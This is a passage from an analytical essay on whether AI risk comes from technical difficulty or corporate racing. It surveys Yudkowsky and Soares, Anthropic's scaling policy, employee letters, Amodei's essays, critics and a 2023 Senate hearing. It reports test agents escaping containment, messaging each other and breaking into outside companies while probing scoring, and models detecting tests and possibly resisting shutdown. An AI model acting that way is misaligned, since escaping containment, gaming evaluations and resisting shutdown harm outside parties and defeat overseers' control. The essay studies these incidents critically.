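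Another signatory, William Saunders, was more specific when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Saunders (2024) said he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". He described long periods when weak security would have let hundreds of engineers steal the company's most advanced models. A careful company could have fixed that with existing methods. But he also said that nobody knew how to make AGI safe and controllable, and that developers would need new methods for systems that could hide their misbehaviour. He asked for outside oversight of any organisation that imposed such risks on everyone, even one that behaved well.

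### If anyone builds it

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known popular statement of the technical-difficulty diagnosis. They argued that if anyone, even a careful developer, builds a superintelligence with something like current methods and understanding, everyone will die.

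Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust an enormous set of numbers over and over until the output improves, rather than writing a modern model line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a system as "grown, not crafted", meaning that the engineers understand the procedure that produced it but not what the numbers have come to do.

The second step is that a system grown this way will probably end up wanting something other than what its makers rewarded. The comparison is again to human evolution, which favored ancestors who found energy-rich food and left us with a taste for sweetness. We now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy, such as sucralose, which would have been hard to predict from the conditions that shaped the taste. In the same way, a model's preferences might match its makers' wishes during training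 but differ from them once it has options it lacked in training.

A superintelligence with strange preferences would have uses for the matter and energy people depend on, and little reason not to take them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would also win any conflict. They do not claim to know how, but they compare the situation to playing a chess program, where someone can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

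Finally, they return to Yudkowsky's argument that engineers must succeed on the first critical try. They compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch, and to a nuclear reactor, where a fault can grow faster than the operators can respond. They see AI developers as more like alchemists, without the mature theory that engineers in those fields have of how their machines work.

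Reviewers disputed several of these steps. Clara Collier objected in *Asterisk* that the argument relies on a sudden leap in ability that the book does not defend. If systems improve gradually, each generation gives engineers evidence about the next, and there may be no single decisive attempt. A defender can answer that there must still be a first system strong enough to win, even if progress is gradual. The central question is still how much engineers can learn about that system from earlier ones.

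The book harshly criticizes AI companies, but its case does not depend on their faults. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops everyone, including governments, from building superintelligence, and they would want it even if every frontier lab were honest, patient and well managed.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that people can do so "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people soon signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

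The condition about scientific consensus implies that what is lacking is knowledge. Neither a truce among companies nor a single careful monopoly would satisfy it. The condition about public support addresses a different worry, that a few people would be deciding for everyone, which would remain even if the science were settled. The introduction to the statement mentions that leading companies intend to build superintelligence but does not mention competition between them.

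The Institute's two texts moved from corporate racing to technical difficulty, the reverse of the shift usually attributed to the movement. In 2023 it complained of an "out-of-control race" and asked for a six-month pause. In 2025 it didn't mention the race and made its proposed ban depend on a scientific result. The change may have been one of presentation, to suit a broader coalition, but it certainly doesn't show that the technical argument had disappeared. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the 2025 text, had also endorsed the employees' 2024 letter about financial incentives, and evidently saw no need to choose between the two diagnoses.

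### Anthropic changes its pledge

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company presented itself as the most cautious of the frontier labs. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

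This resembles a result of the 2013 race model, in which a leader that can see its rivals' capabilities is only as careful as its lead allows. That result was a prediction about rational teams, and Anthropic adopted a version of it as a rule for itself.

Anthropic weakened a safety commitment in public and cited its competitors as the reason. In some ways, this is better evidence for the corporate-racing diagnosis than anything the employees had produced. But the commitment concerned a situation that might arise later, so its removal does not show that Anthropic had skipped a test or released a model it believed to be unsafe. Competitors are also a convenient reason to give for dropping a promise that had become burdensome, and the policy's text does not show how much they influenced the decision.

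### The agents that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computers. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as Axios (2026) reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency described those tests as misconfigured.

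In his newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto gave two possible explanations, an uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". He called the difference irrelevant to his point that the problems had become real, though it matters a good deal to anyone deciding what to do next.

The technical explanation starts with the agents' goals. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and they attacked outsiders in the process. That looks like the mismatch Yudkowsky had described for 25 years between the goal a builder has in mind and the one a system pursues. One badly run company can't be the whole explanation, because more than one developer had such incidents, including the one with the strongest reputation for caution.

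The argument that carelessness was to blame starts with the test environment. Keeping a program off the internet is an old problem with known solutions. A team with plenty of time could have checked the isolation more thoroughly, watched for messages between agents that should have had no contact, and stopped the test sooner. If Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, that error was also avoidable.

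Both explanations can be right because they explain different failures. The lone, unhurried developer could probably have kept these agents inside the test. But if existing methods are as weak as some of the companies' own researchers say, the developer is much less likely to have been able to train agents that would not try to leave. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face without making the agents more trustworthy, and containment may get harder as agents get better at escaping.

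The published accounts show that containment failed, but they don't show that a manager refused a proper check because a rival was about to release something. Investigators of the Uber crash traced a disabled brake to pressure on the engineers. Without a similar finding here, ordinary bad management remains a good explanation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had listed it as a source of danger separate from racing.

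### Employees and employers sign together

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed what its agents had done, employees of the frontier labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They argued that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond what existing safety measures and oversight could handle, according to the summary in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

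The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list of names, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories at the end of the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed. They included Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had both signed the 2024 letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed.

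Chief executives are unlikely to sign a statement that accuses them of much, and this one offers no evidence of neglect and does not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes the statement's argument as being that no single company or country can slow down alone. This repeats the theory of 2013 to 2019, in which competition is a cause of the danger and nobody is to blame. The statement seeks to change the companies' situation so that they can all slow down together.

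OpenAI endorsed the idea in even more cautious terms. It said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The 2023 pause letter had quoted a similar sentence from OpenAI and said that point had arrived. Altman sounded more worried in a podcast interview after the breach. Axios quoted him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. This is a third reason for slowing down, since society would need time to prepare even for AI that did exactly what its users wanted.

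### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage in making a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In a post on X that had more than 115 million views within about a day, he wrote that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

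Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI did not grasp how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his objection to this reasoning. He called it a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take on everyone's behalf, and thought that trying to solve alignment at such speed required extraordinary confidence that there was no better course.

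Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. If he was right, Anthropic's staff were responding partly to an exaggerated view of their rivals. Better information or a credible agreement might then slow the race, which would be impossible if competition alone determined what everyone did.

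His evidence that AI is dangerous was mostly technical. He said that models now often detect when people are testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. He ended his post by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. This is a personal estimate that no existing method can check. His remarks about the research are better evidence, because he runs it. In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he says that Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have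 one. His account fits the technical-difficulty diagnosis, in which developers try hard to make AI safe but do not yet know how.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was writing in a personal capacity, used both diagnoses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He also said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only methods that could "nudge" it towards better behaviour. In his account, the systems are dangerous because of technical difficulty, and people who know this keep making them because of competition.

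### Amodei asks for time

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over computers across the entire internet.

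The essay gives competition a smaller role than its reputation suggests. Amodei wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks "more acute". In his account, competition worsens dangers that exist mainly because companies are learning to build powerful systems faster than they are learning to control them. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately; that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

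Amodei thought an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wanted companies to use the time for: alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing, and "operational excellence", the ordinary competence that would have kept the agents in their test environment. In 2023 Yudkowsky had guessed that making AI safe could easily take thirty years. Both men believed that knowledge was missing and that speed made the problem worse. They disagreed widely about how long that knowledge would take to find, which largely determines whether slowing down is enough or a ban is needed.

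Amodei also defended his earlier refusal to slow down. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But if the models of 2023 could reveal so little about those of 2026, today's models may reveal equally little about a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Amodei answers that current models do cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers can now study the relevant behaviour.

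Amodei's essay also addresses the race between countries. He wrote that not building AI would place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, points to the tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. It adds that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Companies that cannot check on one another have less reason to keep a promise to slow down.

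Other executives agreed quickly and briefly. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Neither man said which of Amodei's causes he accepted, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. OpenAI had meanwhile told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The new model shows that agreement alone had changed little, but it doesn't prove that Altman's agreement was insincere, since an executive can want everyone to slow down and still speed up until everyone does.

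In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted the racing diagnosis, answering Amodei's sentence about the race to the bottom with "Yes, absolutely". But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly under Amodei, whose company he thought was winning.

In November, Amodei returned to the question of cause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it, and he rejected the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. He thought the right choices could make the risks very small.

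This is close to saying that careful builders would usually succeed, which is in tension with Hubinger's admission two months earlier that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if the right choices include waiting until somebody has a plan, but Amodei did not go that far. He considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable, although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

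He called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but described an opposing force he named the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He conceded that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI had accepted the same tradeoff in its 2018 Charter.

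## Whether each diagnosis excuses the companies

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several frontier labs were saying that their technology was hard to control and that competition made the problem worse. Some critics of the industry think blaming the technology protects its makers, and there is a similar complaint about blaming the race. If both complaints are right, a company can accept either or both diagnoses without having to answer for what it does.

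### Blaming the machine

The complaint about technical difficulty comes mostly from researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The technical-difficulty diagnosis places the danger in the machine, in what a future system might do if it has the wrong goals.
2. A fault in a machine is an engineering problem, and the people best placed to solve it are the engineers who build such machines, most of whom work for a few companies.
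3. Disputes over who owns AI, whose labour it depends on and whose data it uses then become part of the engineering problem, or drop out of the discussion.
4. Companies therefore gain authority over decisions that belong to the public, and escape blame for what they are doing now.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They call the underlying mistake "symptomatic reductionism", explaining a problem by its most visible sign and ignoring the institutions that produced it. Residents of a town may object that a data centre strains their electricity grid, and artists may object that a company copied their work, but nobody has to answer them while the public argues about whether some future system will escape human control. Decisions about energy and labour start to look like matters for experts, which Luccioni and LaCroix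 call depoliticisation.

They cite the attack on Hugging Face as one example. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like quirks of behaviour, when people could have judged the failures by familiar standards of corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that people who do so ask how to align it, but not what kinds of AI a society wants or who should build them. They also think distant risks suit companies because they cost nothing now. If AI stays controllable, profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A rule against discrimination, by contrast, might cost companies money this year. AlgorithmWatch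 says it takes long-term risks seriously too, and objects mainly to how much attention they get.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI industry with tobacco. In Kayser-Bril's account, cigarette executives met in a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk up a future danger so that present ones look small and only the makers seem able to control what they have made. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning that AI could cause extinction and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the companies had written. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked.

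### Whether talk of extinction has these effects

Critics can show that companies benefited after people began to talk about extinction, but that doesn't prove the talk was the reason. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) listed four effects that critics attribute to such talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms.

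Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, dominated policy debates without talk of extinction, and usually played dangers down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the critics would predict.

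These are good answers to the claim about causes, but some have dated quickly. In 2025 Swoboda and colleagues wrote that there was limited evidence of companies steering discussion towards future risks. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were doing so in essays and at the United Nations. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and so has a stake in the answer.

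The history of the warnings is better evidence against the critics. Yudkowsky published his version in 2001, when he had no product to advertise and OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. Luccioni and LaCroix describe chief executives, chief scientists and major investors as the main people spreading the alarm, which may be fair for 2026, but the companies took up an argument that other people had made first. They may have done so because it suited them, but that would have very little bearing on whether the argument is correct.

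Swoboda and colleagues argue that concern about one kind of AI risk can increase concern about others, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. Loi and colleagues think the conflict goes deeper. If someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result will outweigh any injustice to people alive today. This is a fair objection to anyone who reasons this way, but it doesn't apply to someone like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who fears that AI could kill everyone within a decade and can make his case without counting future generations.

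### Why ignorance is a poor excuse

The weakest step in the critics' argument is the claim that treating AI danger as an engineering problem gives engineers authority over it. Patients defer to surgeons because surgeons know how to operate. If nobody knows how to control a powerful AI system, the public has no reason to leave decisions about it to the companies' engineers. The claim holds only if the problem is hard enough to need specialists but easy enough that they will solve it. Some companies do describe the problem this way, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it admitted that it had no solution and set up a team to find one. But anyone who believes that even careful developers would fail has a reason to stop companies from building these systems.

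*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by MIRI with manifestos by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance without restraint, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. No company could use MIRI's position as an excuse, because MIRI faulted AI companies and researchers for not taking the danger seriously enough and called for an international "off switch".

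Oldenburg and Papyshev also found determinism in all three texts. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments act together, Andreessen expects prosperity if governments don't interfere, and DAIR expects deeper inequality unless communities resist. People who fear AI itself are therefore not the only ones who see the future as largely fixed, though a comparison with only one text from each camp can't show how common this view is.

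An unpredictable product is also a reason to expect more of its owner. A zoo that cannot predict a tiger's behaviour has good reason to build a higher fence. Likewise, the less OpenAI understood about its agents, the more reason it had to check that they could not leave the test. Luccioni and LaCroix are right that calling the agents "rogue" is no defence, and someone who holds the technical-difficulty diagnosis can agree.

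The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer with the advice "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues discuss this as an argument for not worrying, since people will have many chances to stop before a disaster. They doubt that the later chances, such as switching off a system that already outthinks us, would help much. If so, preventing a disaster depends almost entirely on the decision to build, which people at identifiable companies make. Even if nobody is at fault for alignment being hard, a company that knows it is hard and builds anyway has chosen to take that risk.

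Not every AI disaster should be put down to human failing. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if any lack of foresight counts as a failing, then disasters in every technology are human failings, and saying so doesn't help anyone prevent a particular one. Finding out which failings matter requires studying how the systems go wrong, which is again a technical question.

Part of the critics' complaint still holds. A treaty that only stopped companies from building superintelligence would let them continue everything else, including building data centres and copying artwork. DAIR thinks that people should be able to refuse any harmful system, and that the communities it affects should share in the decisions. The technical-difficulty diagnosis was never meant to cover those disputes. Someone who holds it can also support DAIR's demands, but would need other reasons to.

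### Blaming the race

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe an odd contrast between researchers who work on present harms and those who work on alignment. The first group tends to hold developers responsible for solving the problems, despite seeing them as social and therefore harder to solve. Alignment researchers see the problems as technical, which ought to put them within developers' power, but doubt that developers can do much. In the common stereotype, they think that economic competition and rivalry between states partly decide the outcome whatever any individual does. Bristow and colleagues warn that the stereotypes are crude, and note that both camps count competitive pressure among the root causes of harm.

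A company that wanted to use this pressure as an excuse could argue as follows:

1. If we slow down alone, we will lose ground to our rivals.
2. Our rivals will build the dangerous system anyway, so nobody will be safer.
3. Nobody deserves blame for refusing to make a large sacrifice that would help no one.
4. We therefore deserve no blame for racing, and neither do our rivals, who can say the same.

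The 2013 race model supports the claims about what would happen, because one careful team among five barely changed the risk. But the argument is wrong about blame. Explaining why someone did something is different from justifying it, which means showing that it was right. A man's debts may explain why he robbed a shop without justifying the robbery. Someone who excuses an act accepts that it was wrong but denies that the person who did it deserves blame. For example, a driver has an excuse for helping bank robbers escape if he does it because one of them is pointing a gun at him.

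Competition explains a good deal of what AI companies do, but it would excuse them only if it were something like duress, as when a getaway driver has a gun to his head. A company faces a lesser threat, the loss of customers, investors and influence, and it chose to enter the race. Anthropic's founders left one company in the race to start another, which now plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years to stay in it, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Unlike the driver, Anthropic is also raising money to take part. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

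The claim that restraint would help no one is harder to answer. In a firing squad of ten, a soldier who lowers his rifle saves nobody, because the other nine will still fire. Most people would still say that someone in the squad is responsible for the death. Someone who judges acts only by their results may disagree, but would have to count all the results. A company that stopped and explained why might influence regulators, its own staff and its rivals' staff, none of whom appear in the 2013 model.

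Executives often argue instead that it is better for careful people to lead the field than reckless ones. They are then justifying racing as the right choice, which is hard to reconcile with saying they had no choice. The justification also works only if their company is more careful than its rivals. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports Anthropic's statement that about 6 per cent of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic also told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, talented staff and safety. One week at one company can't show whether 6 per cent is too little. But competition doesn't dictate the exact figure, so it is reasonable to ask whoever set it why they chose 6 per cent rather than 8.

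### Companies that held back

Competition still leaves companies a choice, because some have slowed down on their own. In the last week of September 2026, the L.A. Times reported, OpenAI held back a new model because it had done badly in safety evaluations. OpenAI had also recently paused training of its most advanced models. Altman had signalled that the company would not go public while the safety risks were mounting, although Anthropic was preparing to do so. According to Geoffrey Hinton, Google had also been careful with its AI until Microsoft launched the new Bing.

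These cases show that a company can hold back, but not that it can do so for long. Google's restraint ended when a competitor moved, and Anthropic has given up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. OpenAI's decision was only days old when the newspapers reported it. It may also have been partly self-interested, because a model that fails safety tests can be a bad product as well as a dangerous one, particularly for a company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers.

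How far competition reduces a company's blame should therefore depend on how much the precaution would have set the company back. A company that gives up a year of progress could lose its place among the leaders, so it is understandable, if not admirable, that few volunteer. Checking that a test environment is closed would set a company back far less, and one that skips this check can't plausibly blame its rivals.

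### What executives gain from their warnings

The companies' public warnings draw on both diagnoses. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (September 2026), the Associated Press asked what the companies' executives had to gain from these warnings. It suggested that the companies might be hoping to win public favour before the November midterm elections, to look like cautious market leaders before selling shares, and to set the terms of their own supervision.

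The last of these has the most specific evidence. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's centre for testing AI models, observed that the companies were promising to write their own auditing rules and choose who would apply them, and were not asking for more of the centre's oversight. Stosz now works for an independent evaluator, so he has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check what the companies have and haven't asked for.

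The other suggestions are more speculative. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the leading companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors, by looking like the safest choice for investors and suppliers. "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money", he said. But another analyst, Trevor Noren, told the L.A. Times that small investors had "every reason to question" whether companies with such badly behaved models could keep growing. If warnings can also frighten investors away, they are a risky form of advertising. The companies gave their own account to the Associated Press. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

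Like AlgorithmWatch, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, believes the catastrophic risks are real, and he accused the executives of using up the political will to address them. His criticism is more awkward for the companies than Shoker's because he already agrees that the danger is serious, so they can't answer him by insisting that it is.

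Financial motives are a reason to check executives' claims, but they don't make those claims false. If a plumber who would earn money from replacing a boiler warns that it may explode, the sensible response is to ask a second plumber. Bristow and colleagues list many ways talk of existential risk helps AI companies, from publicity and recruitment to influence over regulation, but they leave open whether the risk is real.

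### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded companies in the United States have to describe the main risks to their business in an annual filing called a 10-K. They can be sued or fined for false or incomplete statements, so they have a financial reason to be careful about what they say about AI in these filings. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 filings covering 2020 to 2024 and found that the share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent to 43 per cent.

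They then read 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 filings of 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. On average, each of those ten wrote 17 sentences about legal risks such as new regulation, 11 about competition and 8 about risks to society. When discussing risks to society, these companies often blamed outsiders who might misuse their models or supply faulty data, and rarely acknowledged their own part. Meta, for example, warned that it might not have "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use the technology. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities in AI systems, job losses or damage to the environment.

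The large technology firms mostly told what Deborah Stone would call a story of intent, blaming people with bad intentions outside their own companies rather than technical difficulty or corporate racing. This protects a company better than either diagnosis, because a critic can respond to those by asking why the company built the technology or joined the race.

The filings also count against the idea that the whole industry plays up extinction. Kayser-Bril could reply that companies issue such warnings only where doing so does them no harm, and the filings fit that explanation too. An omission from a 10-K is weak evidence either way, because the law requires companies to disclose only risks to the business, and a company that admits to a technical fault may invite a lawsuit. The ten firms included Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly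 traded.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in 2026, it attributed the danger partly to its own products and the speed of its own work. Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in its rival SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned about misuse by outsiders, but also that its own models might resist being shut down and that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In an earlier draft, which journalists saw in September, it acknowledged that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can judge their safety.

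Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies about to sell shares commonly list many risks. They have good reason to, because investors who have read about a danger will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them. The list would be a poor defence against someone outside the company who was harmed by a model and had never bought shares or agreed to take the risk.

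## What governments took up

Warnings to investors do little to protect everyone else, who must rely on governments. Officials in London and Washington began to take the danger seriously in 2023, and many came to accept that AI was poorly understood or that its makers were careless. Few blamed competition between companies for the danger, and when politicians spoke of a race, they increasingly meant one that their own country had to win.

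### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than two months after the pause letter, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long criticised the methods behind current AI. The senators heard both diagnoses, mostly from Marcus, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

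Marcus described a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, wide deployment, weak regulation and inherently unreliable systems. He said competition between search engines had forced Alphabet, Google's parent company, to rush out products and give safety less weight. He said even the makers of these systems don't entirely understand them. Developers collect examples of harmful requests and train a system to refuse similar ones, but nobody knows how to build a system that understands harm in general. Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued over the same difficulty in 2006, using pictures of smiling faces as an example.

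Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, repeated the phrase "perfect storm". But he and his colleagues kept returning to social media. Congress had let the platforms grow with little regulation, and a 1996 law known as Section 230 protected them from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Several senators regretted this. They concluded that companies do harm when they don't have to answer for it, which could be true even of a company with no rivals and a well-understood product.

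The technical-difficulty diagnosis made less of an impression. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment, and that Altman had not told the senators what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways.

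Altman talked to the senators about whose values companies should align their models to, which assumes that they know how to do it, and didn't mention that alignment was unsolved. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system. Altman came closer to the technical problem when John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for specific rules, and he proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. That assumption blames unusually reckless or malicious people, whereas the technical-difficulty diagnosis applies even to careful developers.

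Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, worried that a few large companies would control the technology. His concern is in tension with the corporate-racing diagnosis, because adding competitors to keep any one company from becoming too powerful may make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 race model, the race is safer with fewer teams. Altman also saw an advantage in having few companies, since governments would have fewer to watch.

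The senators' proposed remedies all targeted companies. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, as for nuclear power plants, and Altman agreed. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, thought industries usually captured the agencies meant to regulate them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. A licence could fit either diagnosis. Nobody could sue after an extinction, though, and the threat of a lawsuit works best against carelessness. If courts asked whether a developer had taken reasonable care, one that had used every known precaution might win even though its model had done great harm.

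When Hawley asked about a six-month pause, none of the witnesses supported stopping development. Marcus had signed the pause letter, but said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to hold back mass deployment instead. Blumenthal warned that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Altman, asked about the dangers of a new agency, said it might slow American industry so much that China made faster progress. From the start of the debate in Congress, competition with other countries was an argument against slowing down.

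Most of the senators blamed irresponsible companies but did not say that a race had made the companies irresponsible. They said they accepted parts of both diagnoses, and they proposed remedies aimed at the companies. In September 2026 Congress was still arguing about whether to pass any of these remedies.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

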